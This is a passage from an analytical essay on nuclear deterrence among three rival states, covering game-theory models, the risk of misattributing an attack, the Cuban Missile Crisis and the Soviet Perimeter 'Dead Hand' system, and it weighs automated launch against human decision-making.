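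That rule makes these duels very different from nuclear deterrence, where everyone hopes for a round without shooting. Retaliation is the other big difference. If Gray could always return fire after being hit, Black would die too and gain nothing by shooting. In *Strategy and Planning for Diterrence and Triterrence*, a report for US Strategic Command, Astorino-Courtois (2021) adds that the "winner" of a nuclear war would lose so much that victory would be indistinguishable from defeat. A third state therefore has little reason to hope for a nuclear war between the other two, though it has good reason to stay out if one starts.

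Weakness can also be more dangerous for a state than for a duellist. The chance of a hit in the duel depends only on the shooter, but in a first strike it also depends on how well the target has hidden its weapons, so a small, exposed arsenal may be the most tempting target. An automated launch system would help such a state if it made retaliation certain, but might turn both rivals against the state if it made the state look like the most dangerous player.

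Deaile (2021), in *The Problem with Three*, applies the three-way duel to the United States, Russia and China. China plays the weakest shooter, because its promise never to use nuclear weapons first resembles firing into the air. Deaile accepts that the aim of deterrence is for nobody to shoot, and concludes that the United States should be the fastest and most accurate gunfighter. The duel doesn't support this conclusion, since the most accurate shooter has the worst odds of surviving. Accurate, fast-firing missiles also make striking first less dangerous, which gives a rival more reason to fear an attack.

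### One defender and two challengers

*Two Against One* (Zagare, 2024) extends perfect deterrence theory to one Defender of the status quo and two Challengers. In this theory, a threat is credible only if carrying it out would be rational. Zagare thinks two-player theory is good enough if the Challengers act as one or pursue unrelated disputes. In the new case, Challenger 2 becomes involved only after Challenger 1 has upset the status quo. Astorino-Courtois gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan with Russia as an opportunistic bystander.

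*Double deterrence* (2023), an earlier version of Zagare's paper, lays out the moves. Challenger 1 makes a demand or does nothing. If it makes a demand, the Defender complies or refuses. If the Defender refuses, Challenger 1 either backs down or starts a conflict, which Challenger 2 may join with demands of its own. If the Defender complies, Challenger 2 may also make a demand, which the Defender then meets or resists.

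There are four types of Defender and three of each Challenger, which makes 36 games. A Hesitant Challenger 1 backs down when defied, a Determined one presses on, and a Cautious one presses on only if it expects Challenger 2 to join. If all three players know each other's preferences, deterrence holds in 26 of the games, and Challenger 2's type makes a significant difference in only four. (This doesn't mean that Challenger 2 matters one time in nine, since nobody knows how common each type is.)

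Challenger 2 can determine the outcome when Challenger 1 is Cautious and the Defender would rather give in than fight. If Challenger 2 is ready to join, Challenger 1 will press on even if the Defender refuses, so the Defender gives in. If Challenger 2 would stay out, Challenger 1 would back down when refused. The Defender can then safely refuse, so Challenger 1 makes no demand.

When the players are unsure of each other's preferences, Challenger 2 matters most if the threats of both the Defender and Challenger 1 are moderately credible. A Defender with a highly credible threat deters any Challenger 1, and a Defender with almost no credibility invites demands regardless of Challenger 2. Between these extremes, a Cautious Challenger 1 may make a demand or hold back, depending on what it expects Challenger 2 to do. If Challenger 1 is rising or the Defender is declining, Zagare expects this dangerous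 middle range to occur just before or just after the two reach parity.

Zagare concludes that the Defender should concentrate on deterring Challenger 1, since Challenger 2 then never gets an opportunity to challenge. Challenger 1 is whichever challenger moves first, and may be the weaker of the two. The conclusion depends on the Challengers acting independently and on the order of moves. It also assumes that a resolute Defender would rather fight both Challengers than comply with the first demand, which is a strong assumption when both have nuclear weapons.

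Automation could weaken the conclusion. A Cautious Challenger 1 would behave like a Determined one if it knew that Challenger 2 had an automated system that would join any war against the Defender. The Defender could then no longer put off dealing with Challenger 2. In the model, each player also has time to see the previous move, but states might not have that time if their systems act within seconds of each other.

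Zagare advises leaders not to try to change the game during a crisis, because such manoeuvres are poorly understood and generally fail. Switching a launch system from manual to automatic mid-crisis, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest, would be such a manoeuvre.

### Whether any coalition is stable

The states in Zagare's model can't make binding agreements, but players in cooperative game theory can. The theory is used to work out which agreements would last. The core is the set of outcomes that no group of players could improve on by breaking away together. If the core is empty, every possible agreement gives some group a reason to break away.

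Suppose three states divide 100 units of benefit, and any two can shut out the third and keep everything. If A and B take 50 each, C can offer A 60 and keep 40, and then B can make A or C a better offer. Under any division, some pair gets less than 100 in total and would gain by breaking away, so no division is stable (the core is empty). But if a pair acting alone could secure only 60, an equal three-way split would last, because each pair would already get about 67.

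Air University's *Asymmetric Core* (2026) applies this idea to nuclear states. It claims that adding regional nuclear states to three major powers empties the core and makes simultaneous global stability "mathematically impossible". The claim appears in a one-paragraph abstract with no payoffs, model or proof. In the example above, the same three states had an empty core or a stable agreement depending on what a pair could win, so the claim can't be assessed without the payoffs.

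The abstract cites Lindelauf's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Algorithmic Age* (2020) as calling for an axiomatic foundation for deterrence. Lindelauf argues that game theory shows what decision makers ought to do, even when it doesn't describe what they actually do, and that rational deterrence theory will matter more as algorithms enter nuclear decisions. This argument supports using game theory but doesn't establish that nuclear coalitions are unstable.

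Formal models give mixed results. Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000), in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*, studied duels among three perfect shots whose first priority is to survive and whose second is to have as few surviving opponents as possible. If all three fire simultaneously, the outcome in which everybody survives is in the core. If they take turns for more than one round and the two later shooters both dislike the first shooter most, the core is empty. Without an enforceable agreement, universal restraint is not an equilibrium in any of these duels. With simultaneous fire over several rounds, nobody survives in equilibrium, so the weakest player's advantage disappears too.

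*Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) gives the Air University claim some indirect support. In its model, nuclear weapons alone can't produce a stable network of alliances, whatever the countries' strengths. Stability requires trade or some other consideration. The standard result is that there is always a settlement that every side prefers to war, but Gallop (2016) adds that this result comes from studying only two players.

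An empty core would mean that, whatever alliances formed, some group of states could do better by forming a different one. That wouldn't make nuclear war likely, because a state with a secure second strike can still deter an attack on itself, whichever side its neighbours join.

### Whether three great powers are less stable than two

Krepinevich argues that China's rise to nuclear parity with the United States and Russia would make both arms races and crises more dangerous. If each of the three had 1,550 deployed warheads, the limit New START set for Russia and the United States, American planners might want 3,100 to match the other two combined, Russian planners might want the same, and China would not want to lose parity. The three states cannot all have as many warheads as the other two combined.

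Krepinevich makes a similar argument about retaliation. In 1964 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 400 surviving weapons would be enough to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society. If the United States had 400 weapons left after an attack and used them against China, it would have too few to deter Russia. It would therefore need 800 weapons to survive, and arguably a force of 3,100 before the attack.

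However, the second argument doesn't require more warheads. Saving 400 of 1,550 weapons means that 26 percent survive. If the United States could raise that share to 52 percent by hiding or protecting its weapons better, about 800 would survive without it building any more. Krepinevich grants that submarines might provide such a force for now, but points out that they eventually have to return to port.

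Parity is a harder problem because it concerns rank. *Hvylya's No nuclear deal can satisfy U.S., Russia and China at once* reports an analysis by Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution. They argue that the United States can't accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, while Russia and China won't accept a combined total below the American one. New START has since expired. Ariga, in *Who Wants Stability?*, doubts that the three governments even share a definition of stability. However, the Atlantic Council study found surprisingly little arms racing among them up to 2022, which suggests that they may insist on parity less than Nelson and O'Hanlon assume.

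The opposite view is that additional nuclear states make everyone more careful. Zagare cites Kenneth Waltz's 2012 argument that an Iranian bomb would stabilise relations between hostile states. Zagare rejects the underlying theory as self-contradictory and notes that analysts have used it to argue both for and against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Krepinevich considers a more specific argument for caution, that an attacker that uses up weapons on one of two rivals becomes more vulnerable to the other. The argument extends Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. Krepinevich replies that a state in a crisis may believe that it must strike first or be struck, and that the victim of an attack would be exposed to the third state as well.

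Both effects can be added to the earlier first-strike calculation, in which a state lost 30 by striking first and 100 by being struck first, so the threshold was 30 percent. Suppose the third state then takes advantage of whoever is weakened. If the attacker and the victim each lose another 20, the threshold rises to 50/120, or 42 percent, and the scorpion argument is right. If only the victim loses another 20, the threshold falls to 30/120, or 25 percent, and Krepinevich is right. The third state encourages caution if a first strike leaves the attacker badly depleted, and haste if the attacker can disarm its victim with a few accurate missiles. Technology that makes first strikes more efficient is therefore more dangerous among three rivals than between two.

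This comparison leaves out the additional ways a war might start. The Wilson Center's *Tripolar Instability* considers accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation among the three powers, and concludes that governments can manage the resulting tensions but can't resolve them. Matt Korda, an analyst whom Astorino-Courtois interviewed, warned that a breakdown of stability between two countries could spread to others. There is no direct historical test, because no three states have ever had large nuclear arsenals of similar size.

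### Answering the wrong state

A state with only one nuclear rival could usually guess who was responsible for a nuclear attack, but when it has several, its systems also have to identify the attacker. The origin of a missile launched from a known silo is clear, but the origin of a submarine-launched missile or a cyberattack on a command network may not be.

Suppose A is in a crisis with B, and A's planners think there is a 95 percent chance that any attack would come from B and a 5 percent chance that it would come from C. A's sensors identify the attacker correctly 90 percent of the time. If they point to B, the chance that B is responsible is 99.4 percent. If they point to C, the chance that C is responsible is only 32 percent, because a misidentified attack by B is more likely than a correctly identified attack by C.

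A machine that follows the sensors will retaliate against the wrong state after 10 percent of attacks. A machine that always picks the likelier culprit will do so after only 5 percent, but it will retaliate against B every time, even when the sensors correctly point to C. This gives C an opportunity to start a war between its rivals by attacking A, especially if C knows how the machine works.

The designers could require 99 percent certainty before an automatic launch and refer other cases to a person. The machine would then fire only when the sensors indicated B, and would hit the wrong state after about 0.5 percent of attacks. However, C would face no automatic retaliation, and people would have to resolve the most confusing cases, perhaps in only minutes.

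The risk of misattribution also weakens deterrence before any attack. As in the red-line example, a threat works only if obeying it is sufficiently safer than defying it. If A's machine might punish B for something C did, obeying is less safe for B and attacking is less dangerous for C. A could threaten to retaliate against both, which would give B a reason to restrain C. But if C attacked anyway, A's retaliation would also hit B, which had done nothing to start the war.

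Astorino-Courtois notes that with three nuclear peers it may be unclear whom a deterrent threat is aimed at, or who is aligned with whom. State A could build an automated system to deter C, and B might think A was preparing for war with B. The experts interviewed for the report thought a nuclear war among the three was unlikely, but largely agreed that miscalculation and miscommunication would cause one if it happened.

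## History: what the Cuban Missile Crisis shows

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and over the next thirteen days the two countries probably came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. People made every important decision, so we can ask what a fixed rule or a faster system would have done instead. The evidence is unusually good because President John F. Kennedy secretly taped meetings with his advisers, and former officials and scholars from both sides began meeting at conferences in the late 1980s, often bringing documents, as *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* recounts.

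### The missile gap

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, but in the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviets were building them faster, and Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) cites American reconnaissance that found only four operational Soviet missiles able to reach the United States from Soviet territory. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, said publicly that the Soviet Union was behind.

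A year later the Soviet Union had about 40 such missiles and the United States about 200. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* puts the total stockpiles at about 27,000 American and 3,000 Soviet weapons, or nine to one. Katzenstein's *The Missiles of 1962* (2025) gives a ratio of 17 to 1. The ratio depends on which weapons are counted, but the American lead was huge either way.

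The Soviet Union planned to install about 40 missiles in Cuba, some able to reach Washington and others most large American cities. This offered a quick way to reduce its strategic disadvantage. Kahan and Long, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, argue that American and Soviet strategic policies of the early 1960s interacted in ways that helped cause the crisis. This looks like a security dilemma, because the Americans armed to close a missile gap that did not exist and so increased the Soviet Union's disadvantage.

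It is harder to establish how much this influenced Khrushchev. He also feared an American invasion of Cuba and wanted to counter Chinese influence there. According to Dixit and colleagues, he planned to travel to New York once the missiles were ready and issue an ultimatum over West Berlin. The missiles would still have left the United States far ahead. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought they changed the military balance "not at all", though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. Inferiority probably made the gamble more attractive to Khrushchev, but if he had only wanted to catch up, he could have waited until he had more missiles and submarines at home.

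The automation game depends on what each state believes about its rival. The missile gap shows that such beliefs can be badly wrong, even about large objects that reconnaissance can photograph.

### A week in secret

Kennedy saw the photographs of the missile sites on 16 October. In September he had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting such missiles in Cuba. Bernstein quotes him telling his advisers that first day, "Last month I should have said we don't care." But because he had given the warning, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger. The warning was a commitment in Schelling's sense, and it failed because the deployment was already under way when he made it. The two sides were now bound to incompatible positions, like Schelling's two bargainers.

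Until the morning of 18 October, the advisers seriously discussed only military action: bombing the missile sites, bombing more widely, or invading. That morning Kennedy talked about starting air strikes at the weekend. McNamara had suggested a blockade two days earlier, but it gained support slowly. Some advisers turned against a surprise attack after George Ball of the State Department compared it to Pearl Harbor. Others changed their minds on learning that the military would rather do nothing than bomb only the missile sites. On 20 October the blockade won a straw vote by 11 to 6.

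They had this time because, as Prologue Magazine points out, neither Khrushchev nor Cuba's leader, Fidel Castro, knew that the Americans had found the sites. A system built to carry out the advisers' preferences of the first two days would probably have bombed Cuba. Decision-support software might have done better, since it could have listed a blockade among the options on the first afternoon, but McNamara thought of one almost that quickly. Persuading people took the rest of the week, and faster analysis would have shortened that only if they had trusted it.

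### The quarantine and the letters

On 22 October Kennedy announced the blockade on television. He called it a quarantine because under international law a blockade required a declaration of war. He also said the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union.

The Soviet leadership had decided earlier that day not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The Americans knew none of this. Ships carrying the longer-range missiles stopped or turned back, but others carrying ordinary cargo kept sailing toward the quarantine line.

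On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles in return for a no-invasion promise. The letter took about twelve hours to arrive and decode. Before Kennedy had replied, Khrushchev sent a second, public letter demanding that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. The Soviet leadership had approved both letters and was looking for a better deal, but Kennedy's advisers guessed that hard-liners had put pressure on Khrushchev or even taken over.

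On the evening of 27 October the president's brother Robert took an offer to the Soviet ambassador. If the Soviet Union withdrew its weapons, the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would remove the missiles from Turkey within months. The offer on Turkey would be void if Moscow mentioned it publicly. The next morning Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's agreement to withdraw.

The World Economic Forum's *The Cuban missile crisis at 50* (2012) calls this concession the "buyout" part of the settlement and suggests that it probably mattered more than people thought at the time. Dixit and colleagues report that Khrushchev had decided to back down before the offer reached him. If so, the concession only made his retreat easier.

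Such a bargain would be hard to combine with an automated threat. Suppose the United States had announced a system that would bomb Cuba on Monday unless work at the missile sites stopped. Khrushchev gave way on Sunday, but construction continued for a few days, and the two sides did not settle the details until 20 November. A system that checked aerial photographs would have detected the work and treated it as a violation. Someone would have had to override the system to prevent the bombing, and the chance of an override would have weakened the threat from the start.

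Faster communication would have helped, because it gives leaders more time to think, whereas a faster response leaves them less. The slow letters confused both governments, which set up a direct "hotline" in 1963.

### What the game models explain

Both sides gave something up in the Cuban Missile Crisis. Most analysts first treated it as a game of chicken, in which mutual yielding is not an equilibrium. Chicken does fit Kennedy's public promise of retaliation, which made it harder for him to yield, and the remark by Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that the two sides were eyeball to eyeball and "the other fellow just blinked". Powell's brinkmanship model does not explain the mutual concessions either, since its crises end with one side's victory or with disaster.

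Brams (2001), in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis*, models the crisis as a different game, in which the players can keep making moves. In the table, payoffs run from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American payoff first.

| | Soviet Union withdraws missiles | Soviet Union keeps missiles |
|---|---|---|
| **United States blockades** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States bombs** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

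If each side looked only one step ahead, the two would keep repeating the same four moves. With the missiles in place, the United States would switch from blockade to bombing. The Soviet Union would then withdraw the missiles, the United States would return to a blockade, and the Soviet Union would bring the missiles back. Brams assumes that both sides look further ahead. Once they reach the compromise in the top-left cell, the Soviet Union knows that bringing the missiles back would only lead to the same compromise again, so it stays there.

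This explains why a compromise could last, but not why the Soviet Union sent the missiles or why the United States began with a blockade, because the analysis starts after both decisions. The analysis also treats every move as reversible, which is true of a blockade but not of an air strike or an automatic launch.

Zagare's 2014 model covers the whole crisis. A Challenger (the Soviet Union) can upset the status quo, and a Defender (the United States) can then give in, respond in a limited way or escalate. Either side may escalate further. In the equilibrium that fits 1962, the Challenger acts because it expects no response, or one that comes too late. The Defender limits its response because it thinks escalation would probably lead to all-out war. The Challenger then realizes it has misjudged the Defender, and settles. Zagare chose this equilibrium from several because it matches the events,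 so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. But if this account is right, the peaceful ending depended on the Soviet Union having time to change its mind between moves.

Dixit and colleagues estimate how dangerous the crisis was, which neither earlier model does, by treating it as a game of chicken that lasts thirteen days. Each day, both leaders choose whether to concede. If neither does, disaster strikes with a probability that starts at 1 percent, passes 20 percent around the middle of the crisis and reaches 100 percent on 28 October, when American attack plans would have gone ahead. Each leader's payoff is 1 for winning, −1 for conceding and −C for a disaster. C can be anything from 0 to 10, and each leader knows only his own C. Leaders with a high C concede early, so those who remain are increasingly stubborn. The total probability of disaster in this game is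 nearly 60 percent.

On the model's last day, a leader who concedes loses 1 unless the other concedes too. A leader who defies wins 1 if the other concedes and loses C if the other also defies. Suppose only leaders with a C of 1.8 or less remain. Those with a C above 1.34 (the square root of 1.8) do better by conceding. They make up about a quarter of the remaining leaders, so the chance that neither side concedes is about 56 percent.

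If the whole crisis took place on that one day, with C anywhere from 0 to 10, leaders with C above 3.2 would concede and the chance of disaster would be only 10 percent. Most leaders would concede at once if disaster were otherwise certain, but a small daily risk leaves them tempted to wait. This argument for an automated deadline resembles the earlier finding that two weak threats can be more dangerous than two certain ones. But it assumes that both leaders understand the deadline, believe it and can still deliver a concession in time. The last assumption was doubtful in 1962, when messages took half a day.

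Dixit and colleagues call their inputs guesses and say other values gave similar results. They tried upper limits for C between 5 and 20, which may be low for a nuclear war. In the one-day version, raising the limit to 100 cuts the chance of disaster to 1 percent, so the 60 percent figure should not be taken as a measurement.

People at the time disagreed just as widely about the chance of war. Kennedy reportedly put it at 20 percent when the quarantine began and later at "between one out of three and even". Daniel Ellsberg, then a junior analyst, and his superiors put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, reasoning that the weaker side would have to back down. Ellsberg later decided the higher estimates were right, because the leaders had been losing control to a degree he had not known about. Decision-support systems that relied mainly on counts of weapons might have underestimated the risk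 in the same way.

### What leaders did not control

The most dangerous events came on the weekend of 27 and 28 October. On Saturday a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane after a local commander interpreted his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Earlier in the week Kennedy's advisers had planned to answer such an attack by bombing the site that fired, but Kennedy chose to wait. An automated system following that plan would have attacked Soviet troops within hours or minutes, and the Soviet commander in Cuba had orders to resist an attack by all means except nuclear weapons. News of the unauthorised firing also alarmed Khrushchev and gave him another reason to settle. A quick American reprisal might have kept him from seeing that the danger came partly from his own side.

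Another U-2, collecting radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles went to escort it home. The American pilots were physically able to fire those missiles without asking anyone. The U-2 got away. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken such a plane for a nuclear bomber. An automatic rule that treated any intrusion during a crisis as the start of an attack would have led to that mistake. A better system might have classified a single slow plane as an unlikely start to a nuclear war, much as Petrov judged in 1983 that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles.

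American planners expected an invasion to follow the air strikes, and the invading troops would have faced weapons the planners didn't know about. Reconnaissance had found launchers for short-range rockets, which could carry nuclear or conventional warheads. But according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, American intelligence never detected the nuclear warheads that were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December. At a conference in Havana in 1992, McNamara learned that about 40,000 Soviet troops had been on the island, four times the American estimate, and that they had tactical nuclear weapons. He then put the chance that an invasion would have led to nuclear war at 99 percent.

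Accounts differ on who could have fired those weapons. Katzenstein writes that the local commander controlled them for several days. Dixit and colleagues report that Moscow twice drafted orders allowing him to use them against an invasion, but cancelled both before sending them. The two accounts are compatible if he had the physical means to fire but lacked permission. If Moscow had programmed its first draft into a machine, its later decision to cancel would have had no effect. American software that recommended an invasion would also have lacked the most important fact, that these weapons were in Cuba, however good its reasoning.

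On Sunday morning, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to explode near Tampa, Florida. Katzenstein, drawing on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, explains that someone had loaded a test tape simulating such a launch just as a satellite came over the horizon. Six days earlier Kennedy had promised full retaliation for any missile from Cuba. If the United States had built a system to retaliate automatically on a warning from this radar, it might have attacked the Soviet Union on the day Khrushchev gave way.

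### Submarine B-59

Four Soviet submarines had sailed for Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. Burr and Blanton (2002) note in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the American Navy did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. The log of the destroyer Beale records the charges and the surfacing that evening.

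Accounts differ on what happened on board. In one translated by the National Security Archive, Vadim Orlov, who headed the radio intercept team, says that before the submarine surfaced, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting "we will die but we will sink them all". Savitsky then calmed down, consulted two other officers, Vasily Arkhipov and Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. In a better-known version, which Dixit and colleagues trace to Orlov's appearance at a 2002 conference in Havana, all three officers had to agree to fire the torpedo, and Arkhipov refused.

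Arkhipov spoke publicly about the incident only once, in 1997, and said the danger came after the submarine surfaced. According to the National Security Archive, he described planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the tower, searchlights and bursts of cannon fire. He said the blinded captain could have ordered an emergency dive and then assumed that war had begun. He did not say that Savitsky had ordered a nuclear attack or mention his own part in preventing one.

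Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky did order the dive and the torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway, which delayed Savitsky's descent. Arkhipov, still outside, saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called him back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

Ketov was not on board, Savitsky had died before the 1997 conference, and a report the submarine commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. We therefore don't know whether Arkhipov refused to fire, calmed his captain or only noticed a signal. The accounts agree that Savitsky could have fired without asking Moscow, and that he and Arkhipov had at least a few moments to reconsider.

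A rule to fire when under attack would have been dangerous in every version. Sensors would have detected explosions near the hull underwater, or gunfire on the surface. In Ketov's version, a man stuck in a stairway caused the delay that mattered, and an automatic system would have eliminated that delay. But capable software might also have recognised the explosions as practice charges, or read the American signals before an exhausted crew did.

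### Where machines would have restrained people

The simplest safeguard on B-59 would have been a lock on the nuclear torpedo that opened only with a code from Moscow. Similar locks on the rockets in Cuba and the missiles on the American fighters would have kept a frightened officer from starting a nuclear war alone. A lock on the anti-aircraft missiles might have saved the first U-2. Better navigation equipment that warned the pilot near the Soviet border would probably have kept the second U-2 out of Siberia.

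Machines might also have enforced political instructions that people ignored. McNamara wanted a gentle quarantine, but Dixit and colleagues report that the Navy mostly followed its standard procedures. They also repeat an account that Air Force general Curtis LeMay sent bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's knowledge. Software could have made such flights harder if the president, rather than LeMay, controlled it.

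All these devices make a launch harder to carry out, unlike an automated launch system, which makes one harder to avoid. The devices also work only if people use them. Katzenstein writes that the launch code for American Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for almost twenty years, despite a presidential order in 1962 for more secure controls. A state that fears losing its chance to retaliate has a motive to weaken its own locks, as well as to automate its launch.

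Simple automation could fail as well. On 25 October a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signalling to pilots that war had begun. They were heading down the runway in their nuclear-armed aircraft when an officer drove out to stop them.

### The limits of the comparison

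These comparisons favour people regardless of their skill, because nobody started a nuclear war in 1962 and changing what people did can only make the outcome look the same or worse. If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, the same comparison would probably be used to argue for taking nuclear weapons away from tired captains. A machine that follows a fixed rule is also the easiest kind to criticise. A modern AI system could weigh the political situation as well as the radar signal, but we can't learn from the events of 1962 how reliably it would do so.

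The crisis was hard to control even with only two main players. On 27 October Castro ordered Cuban gunners to fire on American planes and refused a Soviet request to withdraw the order. With three or more nuclear powers, more such decisions could be outside the leaders' control. Above all, the crisis was slow. Kennedy had six days before he had to announce anything, and Khrushchev had another six before he gave way. Leaders with half an hour, or with the 30 to 45 seconds that a Pakistani adviser described in 2025, could not do what Kennedy and Khrushchev did. The history shows how valuable those pauses were, but it doesn't show how a state could replace them.

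Historians also disagree about whether accidental war was ever likely. Michael Dobbs, in a report for the United States Institute of Peace (2008), concludes that the real danger came from something other than the deliberate actions of Kennedy and Khrushchev. Sagan also found many near-accidents in the American forces. The think tank CNAS (2024) argues, however, that wars rarely break out without leaders' authorisation, and cites Kennedy's restraint over the U-2 as an example of how leaders prevent this.

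The historian Marc Trachtenberg questioned the idea of inadvertent war, arguing that it rests heavily on one case, the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) revisits his argument. Trachtenberg held that Germany's chancellor gave up seeking peace that July and let events take their course, rather than losing control of them. Other scholars contest this reading, and it has little direct bearing on 1962, when a junior officer could have fired a nuclear weapon.

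In *Influence of nuclear weapons in the Cuban missile crisis*, Trachtenberg concluded that the nuclear balance did matter. He also found that American officials knowingly accepted a risk of nuclear war and used it to pressure Moscow, although none of them wanted to keep raising the stakes until the Soviet Union gave in. If so, leaders chose part of the danger themselves. That fits his scepticism about accidents, because a leader who chooses to run a risk can still decide what to do when something goes wrong.

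That remaining choice, which Pauly and McDermott also stress, helps explain why the shootdown and the stray plane did not lead to war. An automated launch system would remove that choice. If inadvertent wars are rare because leaders usually have to authorise them, a state that authorises a launch in advance loses some of that protection. A leader who switches a launch system to automatic in a crisis would be doing roughly what Trachtenberg thinks the German chancellor did in 1914.

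## State conduct: what has been automated and what has been promised

Perimeter, a Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", is the closest real case to an automated launch system. It is the best-known example of a system that leaders could switch on in a crisis and that could still bring about a nuclear response after they died. Several promises governments now make about AI would not clearly forbid it.

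### How Perimeter worked

Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and officials who talked to Western researchers after the Cold War. Valery Yarynich, who helped develop the system, described the first four of these steps, and other accounts supply the fifth:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it lies mostly dormant.
2. The system monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
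3. If it detects one, it tests the communication links to the General Staff. If the links work and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is still alive.
4. If the links are dead, it gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
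5. If the officers choose to launch, they fire command missiles, which carry radio equipment instead of nuclear warheads. In flight these broadcast launch orders to missiles and bombers, and by relay to submarines.

Work on the command missiles began in 1974. Engineers test-fired seven between 1979 and 1986, with one partial failure, and the system entered service in January 1985.

The witnesses disagree about the fourth step. In 1992 Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically even if all the commanders were dead. Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chief of the General Staff, said that year that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said in 1993 that engineers had designed such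 a system but that Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev had turned it down on the advice of Korobushin himself.

These accounts are mostly consistent if engineers designed two versions and the military deployed only the one with officers in the bunker. Podvig and the journalist David Hoffman, who describes three officers on duty there, both support this reading. Bruce Blair, the American analyst whose description of an automated system appeared in the New York Times in 1993, later called it semi-automatic.

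Perimeter could start a war by mistake only if someone had switched it on, its sensors were wrong, its communication links failed and the officers agreed to launch. This makes it much safer than a system that a single faulty chip could trigger. But the failures might not be independent. Heavy conventional bombing of Moscow could shake the seismic sensors and cut the links at the same time, though it would leave no radiation to detect. The officers would also have little evidence of their own, since they would be deep underground and out of touch with Moscow while the system indicated that their leaders were probably dead.

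### Why the Soviet Union built it and kept it secret

Soviet leaders feared a strike that would kill them before they could order a response. Accurate missiles launched from a submarine near the coast might have given them less than three minutes' warning. The Soviet Union had been looking for faster ways to send orders since 1967, when it began work on Signal, a system that could transmit any of 30 prepared commands to missile units.

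Another reason, according to Yarynich, was that a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and he died. Aleksandr Zheleznyakov, a Russian writer on rocketry, said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

Consider an example with invented numbers. Suppose a leader thinks that starting a war by mistake would be as bad as leaving a real attack unanswered. Without Perimeter, he expects only a 10 percent chance of retaliation if he waits and the attack is real, so he should launch at once if he is more than 53 percent sure the attack is real. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation after waiting to 90 percent, he should launch at once only if he is more than 91 percent sure. Perimeter could therefore make a false alarm less dangerous, even though it looks like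 a doomsday machine, provided the leader trusts it and it doesn't malfunction.

This second purpose also helps explain the secrecy, because a machine meant to calm its owner works just as well if the enemy doesn't know about it. A machine meant to frighten the enemy is pointless if kept secret, as the title character of *Dr. Strangelove* complains. Announcing Perimeter could also have led American planners to look for the bunker and the command missiles. And it might have added little deterrence, since the United States already expected some retaliation.

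These are inferences from how the system worked. Secrecy still carried a risk, because an American president who did not know about Perimeter might have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, and might have been more willing to try it in a desperate crisis.

The current condition of Russia's Perimeter system is uncertain. Sergey Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that it was operational. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, warned in 2018 that it might stop being effective after the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, presumably because such missiles could reach Russian command posts quickly from Europe. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form. There is no good public evidence on whether Russia has added AI to it.

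Russian politicians now mention "Dead Hand" in public. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev referred to it in an online post aimed at the United States. On 1 August, President Donald Trump announced that, in response, he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's post revealed nothing about the system, and Trump may have been responding more to the insult than to the threat.

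### American and British arrangements

The United States once had command missiles of its own, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which would have broadcast a launch order if ordinary communications had failed. But the system had no sensors to detect an attack and could not transfer launch authority, so someone with that authority had to give the order first.

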